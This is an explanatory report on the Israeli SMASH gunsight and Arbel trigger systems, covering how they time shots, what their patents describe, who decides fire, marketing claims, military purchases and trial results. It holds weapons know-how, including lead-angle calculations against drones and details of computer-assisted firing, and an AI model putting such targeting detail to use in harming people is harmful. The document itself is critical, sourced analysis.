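# SMASH and Arbel: Israeli computerized fire control for rifles and machine guns

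## What are SMASH and Arbel, and how are they sold?

SMASH and Arbel are Israeli devices that use a computer to time shots from ordinary rifles and machine guns. Neither steers a bullet in flight. SMASH, made by Smart Shooter, is an electronic gunsight that tracks a target after the shooter has marked it. Arbel, from Israel Weapon Industries (IWI), works through the trigger. It senses how the gun is moving and times each round after the first while the shooter keeps the trigger pulled.

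Both firms begin their sales pitch with the same problem, which is that a soldier who is tired, frightened and out of breath shoots badly and may not get a second shot before the target disappears. IWI (2024) said in the release that launched Arbel that an enemy appears for about three seconds, but cited no study for the figure. Small drones, which now scout for armies and drop explosives on troops, are even harder to hit. Smart Shooter (2025) describes them as fast, nimble and difficult to stop "even for skilled marksmen".

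A fire-control system works out where to aim a weapon or when to fire it so that it hits. Tanks, warships and combat aircraft have carried such systems for decades. SMASH does both, since it calculates the bullet's path and prevents the shot until the aim matches the calculation. Arbel handles only the timing. It has no picture of the target, so the shooter must still judge how far ahead of a moving target to aim. IWI has not used the term consistently. Its launch release mentions a "built-in fire control system", but Breaking Defense, in *Israel’s IWI unveils new ‘computerized’ Arbel firing system for rifles, LMGs* (2024), reported the same week that the firm did not describe Arbel as exactly that. IWI's later trade-fair entry, Enforce Tac's *ARBEL*, calls it an "Intelligent Fire Control System".

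### The two companies

Michal Mor and Avshalom Ehrlich founded Smart Shooter in 2011 after meeting in the missile division of Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, a large Israeli arms maker. Mor told Globes, in *Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons*, that Israel could send a missile through a window in Iran while its infantry went into Lebanon and Gaza with simple iron sights. The founders wanted to give foot soldiers some of the precision their earlier work had given the air force, but found that a rifle sight has to be far lighter, cheaper and tougher than anything they had built for missiles.

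Smart Shooter listed its shares in Tel Aviv in March 2026. It raised NIS 200 million (about $65 million), according to CTech's *Israeli defense tech firm Smart Shooter raises $65 million in IPO*, and existing shareholders sold another NIS 60 million of their shares. The offering valued the company at NIS 900 million (about $293 million), including the money it raised. CTech reported sales of $12.3 million in 2023 and $24.5 million in 2024, with $36.5 million projected for 2025.

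The 2025 revenue figure is the company's unaudited estimate, and it assumed a very strong final quarter. Globes reported in *Smart Shooter raises NIS 200m in TASE IPO* that revenue for the first nine months was $20.8 million, which left $15.7 million for the last three. The firm took in $16.3 million in all of the first half of 2026, 27.3% more than a year earlier, according to CTech's *Smart Shooter Backlog Hits $51.6 Million After Surge in New Orders* (2026).

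IWI is a much broader business than Smart Shooter, known for the Uzi, the Galil and the Negev machine gun. It belongs to the SK Group, a private Israeli defence group founded by Samy Katsav, which had around 2,000 employees in 2024. The group also owns the gunsight maker Meprolight, so IWI can offer an army the rifle, the sight and Arbel in one package. Arbel is one of IWI's many products, while about 90% of Smart Shooter's revenue comes from SMASH systems for small arms.

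### From TrackingPoint to Arbel

Rifles that use a computer to delay the shot until the aim is right existed before SMASH and Arbel. In January 2013 the American company TrackingPoint showed what it called a precision-guided firearm, a complete system of rifle, ammunition, networked scope and guided trigger priced at about $17,000. The shooter marked a target, the scope tracked it and calculated a firing solution from the range and other variables, and the rifle fired when the aim matched that solution. The selling point was first-shot hits at long range, 1,100 metres or more, and the market included hunters and competition shooters as well as snipers. SMASH uses much the same sequence at infantry ranges, but is an accessory for a rifle that the army already owns.

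SMASH first appeared in public no later than October 2018, when the American military press ran a headline about a new optic that "basically guarantees" a kill with each shot. IMPO's *A 'Guaranteed Hit' for Army Assault Weapons* places the unveiling at SHOT Show, an American gun trade fair held each January, though any show after that headline was too late to be the debut. The article also reports that Smart Shooter was working with the gunmaker Sig Sauer on fire control for the US Army's next squad weapon. Israeli forces began using the sight in 2019.

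IWI launched Arbel on 4 April 2024 after about nine years of development, so the work began around 2015, when TrackingPoint's rifle was already known. Kotlarski, in *IWI unveils Arbel accuracy-improvement electronic firing system*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that IWI first developed the device on its Tavor and Carmel rifles, and that Israeli soldiers took it into Gaza in October 2023. The public launch had been due late that year. IWI put it off "because of the events in Israel", as its director for Europe explained in Ynet News' *One bullet will not be enough*. (The firm gives only his first name, Semion, for security reasons.)

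### The versions on sale

SMASH 2000L, also sold as SMASH 3000, is the current sight for individual soldiers. The shooter looks through clear glass on which the device displays its aiming marks. Israelis call the sight Dagger, and the US Marine Corps buys a version called SMASH 2000LE or SMASH 3000SA, according to sUAS News' *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract* (2026). SMASH X4 adds fourfold magnification and an optional laser rangefinder. It also has an aiming mark etched into the glass, so the soldier can still aim if the battery dies.

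The SMASH Hopper is a remote weapon station, a gun on a powered mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance. It weighs around 15 kg, while many rival stations weigh hundreds of kilograms. Smart Shooter offers it on a tripod, a fixed mast, a light vehicle or a small robot.

Arbel comes in two versions, one for AR-15-type rifles and one for the Negev machine gun. On the rifles, which include IWI's own Arad, the buyer replaces the lower receiver, the part that houses the trigger. Two pins hold the new receiver in place, and it adds about 400 grams, mostly from the battery. The first shot is mechanical, as on any rifle, and the computer times the rest. On the Negev, Arbel replaces the grip and slows automatic fire to a rate the gunner can control. Semion told Ynet News that the Negev version is "not about timing the consecutive rounds". Both guns work normally when the battery runs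 out.

### What the slogans promise

Smart Shooter's central slogan is "One Shot, One Hit", which it uses in its sales text for armies and its description of the Hopper. On its home page, the company says the sight "makes sure you hit". Its product manager, Yoav Galster, used similar words in CTech's *Ensuring the hits* (2026). Descriptions of how the sight works are a little more careful. Mor spoke to Globes of an "effectively guaranteed hit", and CTech's report on the half-year results mentions only a "high probability of a hit".

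The slogan also covers only the rounds that the computer releases. In the assisted mode, the rifle does not fire if the sight never lines up with the target, so no miss is counted. A buyer would want to know how often and how soon the rifle fires, as well as how often it hits.

IWI sells on the opposite premise. "One bullet will not be enough," Semion told Ynet News, saying that downing a drone takes four or five rounds in the best case. He argues on price and speed, saying that a standard round costs about a dollar, so an interception costs $10 to $20, and that it takes two to three seconds.

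SMASH has certainly been used in combat, but "combat-proven" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Mor told Globes about video from 7 October 2023 in which the sight helped a wounded soldier hold off a squad alone, and about two reservists who later came to the company to thank her. A seller chose these accounts, and they do not show how often soldiers with the sight hit their targets or how soldiers without it fared in the same fights. IWI's launch release applies "combat-proven" to its small arms in general. When Ynet News asked for operational figures on Arbel, Semion answered that the company keeps "a healthy distance" from them. Even the release for the second version of Arbel, which Mönch published as *IWI introduces next-generation computerized weapon system*, describes the device as still "undergoing rigorous operational evaluation and field testing".

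Smart Shooter tells special forces that the sight will deny criminals and terrorists "the ability to hide behind their hostages", because the computer picks the best instant for a shot through a small gap. It promises police forces that officers will not hit innocent civilians by accident, and it promises armies less collateral damage. These claims have some basis, since a round fired only when the aim is good is less likely to strike the person standing beside the target. But people also shoot bystanders because they mistake them for somebody else, and a sight that follows whatever the shooter has marked will make those shots more likely to hit. The sight may also persuade a shooter to attempt a shot past a hostage that he would otherwise have refused. Smart Shooter comes close to recommending this when it offers "reassurance" to the shooter who commits. IWI's launch release contains no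 promise about bystanders.

The claim about fatigue has the clearest basis in how the devices work, and the two firms word it almost identically. Smart Shooter says SMASH overcomes exertion, fatigue, stress and mental pressure, and IWI says Arbel compensates for "declining physical and mental abilities." A racing heart, heavy breathing and a flinch at the trigger all disturb the gun just before the shot, which is when both devices intervene. Neither device helps a tired soldier who fails to notice the enemy or misjudges what he sees. IWI also claims that Arbel increases lethality, accuracy and survivability by up to three times, but it doesn't explain how anyone would measure survivability.

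The "AI" label appears mostly in Smart Shooter's recent publicity. The company's product page refers to "image-processing software" and tracking algorithms but does not mention artificial intelligence. *Smart Shooter Opens New U.S. Offices in Herndon* (Fairfax County Economic Development Authority, 2026), an October 2026 announcement of the firm's new Virginia premises, describes the SMASH family as combining "artificial intelligence, computer vision and advanced target-tracking algorithms". It does not explain what artificial intelligence adds to the other two. Engineers commonly use machine learning to recognise a shape in video and follow it, so the label may well be accurate, but a buyer can learn little from it about what the sight can recognise.

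The introduction to all4shooters' *IWI Arbel computerised weapon system* describes Arbel as having an algorithm that "knows" when the operator is on target. Semion corrects this in the interview that follows, saying that Arbel monitors only the movement of the weapon and does not track, see or know the target. A rifle held perfectly steady on the wrong spot would therefore still meet its criteria.

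IWI also called Arbel the "world's first-ever revolutionary computerised small arms system". As worded, the claim is false, because TrackingPoint had shown a rifle with a computer and a guided trigger eleven years earlier, and Israeli soldiers had carried SMASH since 2019. A narrower claim might be true, for instance that Arbel was the first device to time a rifle's follow-up shots from the gun's motion alone, without a sight or camera. Semion made a narrower claim when he told Ynet News that Arbel was the first computerised system "we put into light arms", which refers only to IWI's own work.

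### From shooting people to shooting drones

Smart Shooter's founders had in mind infantry combat like that of the 2006 Lebanon war and the 2008–2009 Gaza operation. The company began working on aerial targets when the Israeli army asked for help against incendiary balloons from Gaza. Mor told Globes that this required substantial changes because the background was now sky, the angles were new and the targets did not move as people do. That work left the company ready when drones became the main worry. By August 2026 she was attributing demand in the United States, Europe and Israel to the need for "a precise tactical response against drone threats".

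IWI also shifted its marketing toward drones, and did so faster. At the launch in April 2024, it presented Arbel mainly as a way to hit briefly visible enemies and secondarily as a way to hit drones, and the Negev machine gun was the first weapon to receive the system. In the release for the second version, IWI assigned the machine gun "precision-guided suppression fire" and the rifle the task of shooting down drones. Press coverage also adopted the anti-drone description, and Ynet News' *IWI turns rifles into anti-drone killers* calls the product simply the "Arbel anti-drone system". In November 2026, *Israeli defense company says this trigger is programmed to shoot drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Thailand's defence ministry had begun to field Arbel against drones.

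Arbel did not have to change for use against drones. Semion said that IWI came to see a drone as "no different from other hard targets". Because Arbel has no information about the target, it times shots at a person in the same way.

Both firms still advertise their systems for use against drones and ground targets. Smart Shooter's home page puts counter-drone work first, but further down it also offers the sight against "ground targets", and the company's texts for special forces and police are about shooting people. The Herndon announcement of October 2026 covers both aerial and ground targets. IWI's trade-fair entry presents the "anti-drone solution" as part of a general promise of greater lethality. Smart Shooter is most explicit about the Hopper, whose targets it lists as "dismounted hostiles, vehicles, and small drones".

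## What does the shooter decide, and what does the computer decide?

With both devices, a person chooses the target and pulls the trigger, and a computer controls when some or all of the rounds fire.

### SMASH on a rifle

The shooter first chooses a mode. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000*, the current brochure for the sight, lists a plain aiming dot and computer-assisted modes for day and night. With the plain dot, the computer does not affect the shot.

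In the assisted modes, the shooter points the rifle at the scene and holds down a button near the front hand. Image-processing software marks possible targets in the camera picture, a step the brochure calls "Suggest". *AUSA 2023* (Wasserbly, 2023) describes the mark as a box around the target. Releasing the button locks the sight on to the marked object.

The shooter chooses the target, but the software influences the choice. The US patent behind Smart Shooter's system, *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), describes a selectable area larger than the object, so the shooter only has to point near it. If there are several possible targets, the system can highlight the one closest to the aiming mark. This helps with a small drone against the sky, but when two people are standing side by side, the shooter has to check which one is in the box before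 releasing the button. Some versions in the patent also let the shooter lock on to something the software has not marked, or move the lock to another object or another part of the body.

The software then follows the target as both the target and the shooter move. Ehrlich's system can do this by comparing the target with fixed features in the background, such as a house or a tree. The same features show how the rifle is moving. If the house and the tree both move left in the picture, the barrel is swinging right. One camera can therefore measure both movements, and the computer uses them to predict where the target will be and where the barrel will point.

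Next the shooter pulls the trigger and holds it, which lets the computer fire the rifle. He then has to line up the rifle by hand, and he doesn't know exactly when it will fire. Devin Schweiss, who demonstrated the sight for the company, told Cox (2020), in *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon*, that he lines up the crosshairs where the system shows him and "the system will fire whenever it's a hit".

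The shooter therefore makes his last decision to shoot a little before the shot. If somebody walks into the line of fire in the meantime, the shooter has to notice and react. Neither Schweiss nor the brochure explains how to call off a pending shot. The patent includes a control for unlocking the target. Releasing the trigger should also cancel the shot, because the shot depends on a pulled trigger. Turning the rifle away would keep the aim out of the firing zone.

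The shooter can also override the computer when it is holding fire. Schweiss said the shooter can fire without the lock at any time, for instance at someone close by. Ehrlich proposes several ways to allow this, including a harder or faster trigger pull and an automatic exemption for targets at short range.

### Why the firing zone changes size

Smart Shooter advertises a "dynamically updated firing zone", called the "epsilon area" in the patent. It is the area around the lock-on point that the corrected aim must enter before the computer allows a shot. According to Ehrlich, earlier systems used a tolerance of fixed size and shape. His zone takes its shape from the target's outline and its size from the estimated likelihood of a hit, which can depend on the target's size, range and speed, and on the movement of the barrel.

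Each of these affects the chance of a hit. A large target leaves more room for error, and a distant one leaves less. A person half a metre wide covers an angle of 5 milliradians (thousandths of a radian) at 100 metres but only about 1.7 at 300 metres, the brochure's limit for ground targets. At longer distances, the wind also has more time to push the bullet sideways. If the target is moving fast, a small error in its estimated speed puts the predicted position further off. Barrel movement matters because a swinging rifle keeps turning between the computer's decision and the moment the bullet leaves the muzzle.

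In the patent's illustration, the zone is large when the range is short, the shooter steady and the wind light, and small when conditions are worse. Ehrlich is less definite about fast targets and shaky shooters, writing that the system can adjust the tolerance and allow rapid fire, either to make a hit more likely or to make a miss less likely. Those aims can conflict, because a small zone prevents many misses but may delay the shot so long that the target gets away. Enlarging the zone lets the rifle fire sooner and more often, but with more misses.

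The patent allows both policies. It lists separate settings for snipers, covering fire and returning fire, and another that applies a strict standard to the first few bullets and a looser standard to later ones. The zone can also shrink when other people are moving nearby. Ehrlich gives the zone's size as a percentage of the target's outline, so 50% is half the target's area and 150% would allow shots aimed slightly outside the target. The patent's main claims, which define its legal protection, are narrower and keep the zone within the target's boundaries. Smart Shooter says the SMASH 3000 gives users "greater control over parameters" in its software, but the brochure does not name the parameters or give the size of the zone.

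### Aiming ahead of a moving target

Suppose a 35-centimetre-wide drone crosses in front of the shooter at 15 metres per second, 100 metres away, and the bullet averages 850 metres per second. The bullet takes about 0.12 seconds (100 ÷ 850) to arrive, and the drone moves about 1.8 metres in that time. A bullet aimed straight at the drone passes about five drone-widths behind it. To hit the drone, the rifle has to point roughly one degree ahead of it.

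If the computer overestimates the drone's speed by only 10%, the bullet passes about 18 centimetres ahead of the drone's centre, at the edge of the drone. A sudden turn matters less at this distance. Even if the drone accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it moves only about 3.5 centimetres off the predicted course before the bullet arrives. This deviation grows quickly with range, because the drone has more time to turn.

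The computer also needs the range, because a camera alone measures only how fast the drone moves across the picture. A drone 100 metres away flying at 15 metres per second crosses the view at the same rate as one 200 metres away flying at 30, but the second needs about twice the lead angle. Ehrlich describes estimating range from the apparent size of a familiar object, or measuring it with a laser. Some shooters prefer not to use a laser before firing, because it can reveal their position.

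### What else the patent foresees

Ehrlich filed the application in March 2012, and the US patent office granted the patent in October 2018. A patent can cover ideas its owner never builds, so it does not show which functions Smart Shooter sells. Several of Ehrlich's ideas would give the computer a larger part in choosing targets.

In one claim, the system automatically locks on to the possible target nearest the aiming mark after each shot, so the shooter would choose the first target and the computer would propose the next. The claim does not specify whether he would have to release the trigger between shots. The description also includes a mode for soldiers who are charging and have no time to lock on. In this mode, the computer would permit shots at anything that looked suspicious because of movement, heat or a muzzle flash.

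The description also includes face recognition, which could find a marked person again when he reappears at a window. In a hostage rescue, it could compare faces with stored pictures labelled "friend" or "foe". Ehrlich also mentions mounting the system on a robot. A person would lock on to the target over a video link, and the robot would fire if the computer predicted a hit, so a human would still choose the target.

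The patent also describes ways to restrict the shooter. The system could block fire at friendly forces or into a forbidden area, and a commander could send an order to stop firing, preferably one the shooter could override.

### SMASH on a remote weapon station

The operator of a remote weapon station sees the target through cameras, but the station can also find targets the operator has not noticed. Smart Shooter's brochure for the current model, *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026), lists automatic scanning and target detection, and the station can accept targets from other sensors. When the company showed an earlier Hopper linked to a radar, its US manager told Shephard that the operator receives "target assistance from the AI machine" (*Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations*).

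According to Smart Shooter, a person chooses the target and orders fire. Michal Mor, the chief executive, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) that there is always "a man in the loop making the decision regarding the legitimate target". The soldiers described in that report fire at the touch of a button, and the station shoots only after its software has accounted for wind, distance and speed. Company sources told Lappin (2020) that safety features in the hardware and software ensure that only the operator can fire the weapon.

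Mor said operators can lock the turret on to a particular person in a crowd, or even a particular part of the body. Locking removes one check that exists on a rifle, where the shooter must steer the barrel into the firing zone himself before an assisted shot can happen. If the mount follows the locked target, the operator has to act deliberately to stop a shot he has already ordered.

The 2026 brochure adds a "dual-mode target engagement cycle: Automatic & Manual" without defining either word. "Automatic" could mean that the computer times the shot after the operator's order, as on the rifle, that the station tracks and aims by itself, or that it carries out more of the attack without a person. The statements by Mor and the company sources are evidence against the last reading, but they are four to six years older than the brochure and concerned earlier versions. The brochure does not explain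 how to cancel a shot in either mode.

### Arbel on a rifle

Arbel has no marking step or lock-on. The shooter selects a firing mode, also called "Arbel", aims through an ordinary sight and pulls the trigger. The trigger fires the first round mechanically, so the shooter alone decides when to fire it.

For the later rounds, sensors measure barrel wobble, recoil and small movements caused by the shooter's muscles, and the computer holds each round until the weapon is steady. IWI's figure of four or five rounds in two to three seconds implies gaps of half a second to one second. The Ynet News reporter who tried the rifle described getting used to "a new rhythm".

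On a semi-automatic rifle, the shooter pulls the trigger for every round. With Arbel, he authorises a series of shots with one pull, and the series continues until he lets go. Semion, IWI's director for Europe, told all4shooters that all decisions about engaging a target remain with the user. The computer has no information about the target, so it can't select one, but it does time the second and later shots. A shooter who changes his mind between shots has to release the trigger before the rifle steadies to prevent the next one.

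IWI's patent, *Apparatus and method for improving hit probability of a firearm* (Shneorson, Sagy and colleagues, 2017), describes a somewhat different device. Its computer records the direction of the first shot and permits later rounds only when the barrel is back within a "passing zone" around that direction. It may instead use the direction from a fraction of a second before the trigger pull, because a frightened or inexperienced shooter can jerk the gun as he fires. The patent's example of a zone is 10 milliradians, which is one metre at a distance of 100 metres. Kotlarski (2024) similarly reported at the product's launch that it reads how the shooter holds the weapon shortly before the first shot.

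Semion later gave the first shot a much smaller role, telling all4shooters that Arbel does not rely on its accuracy. A shooter who misses can correct his aim while holding the trigger, and can follow a moving target or switch to another. In the patent, a swing past a set boundary, such as ten degrees, stops the firing until he releases the trigger and starts again.

The difference matters against drones. A rifle following the drone in the earlier example would turn 10 milliradians in less than a tenth of a second and ten degrees in about 1.2 seconds, so a device tied to the direction of the first shot would be of little use against it. IWI may have changed the design as drones became more important, or the patent and launch coverage may never have described the finished product exactly.

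The patent also contains options that do not match the product Semion describes. One uses a camera to compare views of the scene, and another holds back the first round as well. Shneorson and colleagues let the computer end a series by itself, for instance after five rounds or after three seconds without a match. Semion mentions no such limits, only that Arbel works while the shooter holds the trigger.

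For moving targets, Semion says the device distinguishes a deliberate swing from an unwanted wobble, but he does not explain how. The shooter still has to judge the lead. If he aims steadily one metre ahead of the drone in the example, instead of the 1.8 metres needed, Arbel can still release rounds that pass behind it.

### Arbel on a machine gun

On the Negev, Arbel slows automatic fire instead of timing each round. Gunners normally learn to keep control by firing short bursts of three to ten rounds. According to all4shooters, a gunner using Arbel can hold the trigger and correct his aim while the gun fires at the slower rate.

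The gunner still chooses the target and decides when to start and stop firing. The computer sets the pace of fire, which Semion says depends on "operational context and user input". He doesn't specify what the context includes, but it can hardly include the target, which Arbel cannot detect.

IWI has since described the rifle device similarly. In November 2026, Terrill reported the company as saying that the trigger releases a cadence of fire optimised for shooting down drones. This may be a new setting for drones, or just another description of the rhythm produced by waiting for the rifle to steady.

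### In what sense is each device AI?

The label is better supported for SMASH than for Arbel. Smart Shooter says in the SMASH 3000 brochure that "advanced image processing and machine learning" power the sight, and links them to finding and tracking targets. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. A US Marine Corps photo caption by Kulczewski (2025), in *2nd LAAD SMASH 2000L fire control system live-fire training*, also mentions computer vision and machine learning.

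Much of the sight's work doesn't require a trained model. Conventional software can use ordinary physics to calculate a bullet's path and the lead for a moving target, and it can find targets by movement, outline or heat, as the patent describes. Smart Shooter does not specify which steps use a trained model. The company calls SMASH "an automatic targeting and firing system" in *It's not a standard rifle Optic*, a page on its website. The marking, tracking and timing are automatic, but the user selects the target and pulls the trigger, according to the same page.

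Arbel is AI only in the loose sense that it reacts to sensor readings according to a program. Semion's interview and IWI's patent do not mention machine learning. The patent describes a simple test, which compares the barrel's direction with a stored direction. Telling a deliberate swing from a tremor is harder and might involve a trained model, but conventional filters can also do it.

### Who decides what

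| | SMASH on a rifle | SMASH on a remote weapon station | Arbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the target? | The shooter points the sight, and the computer marks possible targets | The operator, the station's automatic scan or another sensor | The shooter |
| Who chooses it? | The shooter, by locking on | The operator, according to Smart Shooter; the brochure does not define "Automatic" mode | The shooter, by aiming |
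| Who orders fire? | The shooter, by pulling and holding the trigger | The operator, by remote control | The shooter, by pulling and holding the trigger |
| Who times the shot? | The computer after lock-on; the shooter when firing without assistance | The computer, after the operator's order | Rifle: the shooter times the first round and the computer the rest. Machine gun: the computer sets the rate of fire |
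| How can the shot be cancelled? | Probably by releasing the trigger or unlocking the target, judging from the patent; turning the rifle away also prevents it | The brochure gives no procedure | By releasing the trigger, which stops any further rounds |

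## Who has bought them, and how well do they work?

Israel, the United States and Britain have SMASH in service, and Thailand began fielding Arbel in October 2026. Almost every published hit rate for either device comes from its maker. Contract sizes are a poor guide to how many have been sold, because announcements often give the maximum a customer may order, which can be far more than it has bought.

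### The United States

In June 2020 the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones selected SMASH as what Smart Shooter called "the only dismounted kinetic solution to defeat drones", meaning the only system a soldier on foot could use to shoot one down (quoted in Wasserbly, 2022, *Smart Shooter awarded contract for new SMASH 2000L rifle-mounted fire control*). The Army ordered the lighter SMASH 2000L in 2022, and Wasserbly reported a year later that the company was supplying more.

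A $13 million U.S. Army order followed in May 2025 for units that try out new equipment quickly, according to Smart Shooter's *SMARTSHOOTER Awarded a $13M U.S. Army Contract for SMASH 2000L Fire Control* (2025). Mor told the defence news site Zona Militar that deliveries would begin in the second half of the year, but declined to say how many sights the money would buy.

The Marine Corps took longer to decide. It was testing the sight in October 2021, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, and held live-fire tests in August 2022. Roaten reported in *USMC to buy Smart Shooter fire control for interim capability* that a Marine official said in April 2025 the Corps was buying 84 kits as a stopgap, after moving at least $10 million from elsewhere in its air-defence budget. The Corps had not yet approved a formal requirement for such a weapon. Major Jason Dempsey, who works on that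 requirement, expected money in fiscal year 2027 for a programme office to build or buy a system that met it. The permanent system could be SMASH or something else.

*US Marines order more smart fire control systems* (Lawrence, 2025) reported the resulting order in July. The Corps told Task & Purpose that it would start issuing the sight that year, with priority for units that had deployed or soon would. By December, Marines in North Carolina were using it to fire at moving drones, as Kulczewski recorded.

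All four services placed orders in 2026 or had orders placed for them. In March, JIATF-401, a task force the Pentagon had set up the previous August to coordinate defence against small drones, ordered about $2.4 million worth for the Air Force. The Army ordered another $10.7 million worth in May, for delivery in the third quarter, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter (2026). The Navy placed its first significant order, worth $1.8 million, in June. The Marine Corps added $3.4 million that month, with options that could bring its contract to about $5.8 million. It expects nearly all of the equipment by the end of 2026, according to sUAS News' *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (2026).

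In September 2026 JIATF-401 signed an agreement with Smart Shooter, as the only supplier, that lets the government order up to $150 million of SMASH sights, training and support over 36 months (The Jerusalem Post, *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*). That ceiling is about eight times the $18.3 million of firm orders from earlier in the year. The government has not committed to spending the full amount, so Smart Shooter does not count the contract in its order backlog, according to Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026). The company's shares rose 31% on the news.

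### Britain

The British Army's experimentation battalion tested SMASH in 2022. In June 2023 the Ministry of Defence placed a £4.6 million order for 225 sights, intended for units at very high readiness, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers*. DE&S, the ministry's equipment-buying arm, placed the order under a five-year framework worth up to £20 million. A ministry spokesperson told Savage, in *British Army to receive new C-UAS capability*, that the version was the SMASH X4.

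In a later Janes article, *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system*, Fiorenza reported that Britain had ordered 500 sights and that 16 Air Assault Brigade had been receiving them over the previous two months, one for each platoon. He was writing from an army exhibition on 11 July of 2024 or later, since the article refers to coverage of a trade show in October 2023. A brigade has far fewer than 500 platoons, so most of the sights must have been for other units, training or spares. Fiorenza does not say whether the 500 include the 225 from 2023.

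The 2023 order works out to about £20,400 ($26,000) per sight, including any support in the price. At that rate, the American orders placed between May 2025 and June 2026 with published values, which total $31.3 million, would buy about 1,200 sights. Smart Shooter says the US military already uses thousands. The announced orders alone do not confirm this, but it is possible, since the calculation omits earlier orders and the Marine order of July 2025, and the American version may be cheaper than the magnified X4.

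### Israel and other SMASH users

*SMASH2000*, an article for the military site We Are The Mighty (Gramegna, 2026), reports that the Israeli army deployed thousands of SMASH sights during its operations in Gaza. Globes reports that soldiers used the sight against attack drones, among other targets, in the war that began in October 2023. Neither source gives the number of engagements or hits. Gramegna also mentions a rumour that Ukrainian special forces have used SMASH.

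Smart Shooter lists Germany and other NATO countries among its users. Its newest customer is an unnamed European NATO member whose defence ministry placed a $1.1 million order in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract*. Delivery is due in the second quarter of 2027, and the ministry may order more until the end of 2028.

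The company also "works with" military agencies in Japan, Taiwan and Australia, which could mean anything from a demonstration to a sale. Gramegna describes an Australian evaluation that includes testing whether the SMASH 3000 can share target data over a network. An earlier agreement with the Brazilian firm Opto S&D was only to explore possible army and public safety uses, according to the drone news site DroneDJ.

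### Who has Arbel?

Israeli soldiers were using Arbel in Gaza before its public launch. In November 2025 Doron Korol, a vice-president of IWI's parent company, said that Western armed forces were already operating the device, but he did not name them (Grevatt 2025, *SK Group closes in on Arbel opportunities in Asia*). He thought Thailand might become the first Asian customer in 2026.

In October 2026, IWI announced that it had delivered Arbel to Thailand's defence ministry. Its staff fitted the system to rifles that the Thai forces already owned, according to Globes' *Thailand procures Israeli drone interception system* (2026), and trained the troops on site. Neither Globes nor The Jerusalem Post's *Thailand receives IWI's ARBEL anti-drone solution* gives a quantity or a price. The $104.4 million that the Post mentions is a Thai emergency fund for many kinds of military equipment. Talks on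 a further order are under way.

Globes also reports that Arbel is in use or undergoing integration in "some 25 other countries", but does not name them.

### What did the Dutch trials find?

The most detailed public results for SMASH come from two trials by the Dutch armed forces. In one, at the village of 't Harde, soldiers with little or no experience with the sight shot at a few commercial drones. Smart Shooter said that every drone fell to a single shot, DroneDJ reported.

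The other trial took place over two days in the Austrian mountains, in fog and blowing snow. The company's announcement, published by sUAS News as *Dutch Army Tests Smart Shooter’s SMASH solution in the Austrian high mountains* (2021), says soldiers hit all 67 drone targets, both hovering and moving, at ranges of up to 200 metres, with up to three shots each. Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* repeats the count but attributes it to Smart Shooter.

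This is a good result, but it is a count of drones hit, not of shots fired. The share of rounds that hit could range from a little over a third, if most drones took three rounds, to nearly all, if most took one. A very low hit rate is unlikely, though. If each round had the same independent chance of hitting, and that chance was below about 65%, the soldiers would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of hitting all 67 drones within three shots each. The trial therefore suggests that the sight worked well under those conditions, but it does not show that one shot is usually enough.

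The announcement also doesn't say how long the soldiers waited for each shot or whether they gave up on any attempts before the rifle fired. It doesn't compare them with soldiers using ordinary sights, so we can't tell from it how much SMASH improved their shooting.

### The advertised figures

| Claim | Who made it | Target and range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH has a 95% hit rate | Smart Shooter, according to Gramegna | Not specified | None |
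| SMASH quadruples a soldier's chance of hitting | The Israeli army, according to Gramegna | Not specified | Soldiers without the sight, presumably; their hit rate is missing |
| SMASH hit all 67 drones, with up to three shots each | Smart Shooter, in sUAS News | Hovering and moving drones, up to 200 m | None |
| Arbel makes a hit two to three times as likely | IWI, in The Jerusalem Post | Static and moving threats, at no stated range | Not specified |

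If the first two claims are both true for the same shooting conditions, soldiers without the sight hit about 24% of the time (95 ÷ 4). A fourfold improvement is impossible for anyone who already hits more than a quarter of the time, so the claim cannot apply to easy targets. It could mean a rise from 20% to 80% or from 2% to 8%, and at 8% a soldier would still miss a drone with most shots.

Sources also give different ranges against drones. Fiorenza, describing a sight with a laser rangefinder, reported that Smart Shooter told Janes SMASH can destroy low-flying drones at 250 metres by day and 100 metres by night. Gramegna gives 200 metres for the SMASH 2000L, and reports engagements at up to 400 metres in trials of the Hopper with heavy machine guns. Army Recognition's *U.S. Orders More SMASH 2000LE Fire Control Systems* (2026) uses "last 100 meters" to mean the final stage of a drone attack,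 for which the Army wants the sight.

These numbers come from different weapons, versions and light conditions, so they are not evidence that the sight has become better or worse over time. They also don't include a hit rate for each distance, which matters because a system that can hit a drone at 250 metres may still miss most of the time at that range.

### Is there time to shoot?

At a US military school in Fort Sill, Oklahoma, instructors teach troops to use SMASH together with a jammer. One person cuts the radio link between the drone and its pilot so the drone hovers, and another shoots it. Paul Bliefernich, an instructor, told Lange (2025) in *Drone busting* that the rifle takes from a few seconds to two minutes to fire after the shooter locks on and starts squeezing the trigger. He attributed the delay to the computer's calculations, but some of it probably comes from the student's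 aiming.

A drone approaching at 60 miles per hour covers 200 metres in about 7.5 seconds and 100 metres in less than four. If the rifle is ready within two or three seconds, the soldier may get more than one shot. A two-minute wait is acceptable only when the drone is hovering or watching from a distance. A drone flying straight at the shooter should be easier to hit than the crossing drone in the earlier example, or one attacking somebody else nearby, because it barely moves across the sight and needs little lead.

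Jamming cannot always keep a drone still, because some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Soldiers have to hit these while they are moving.

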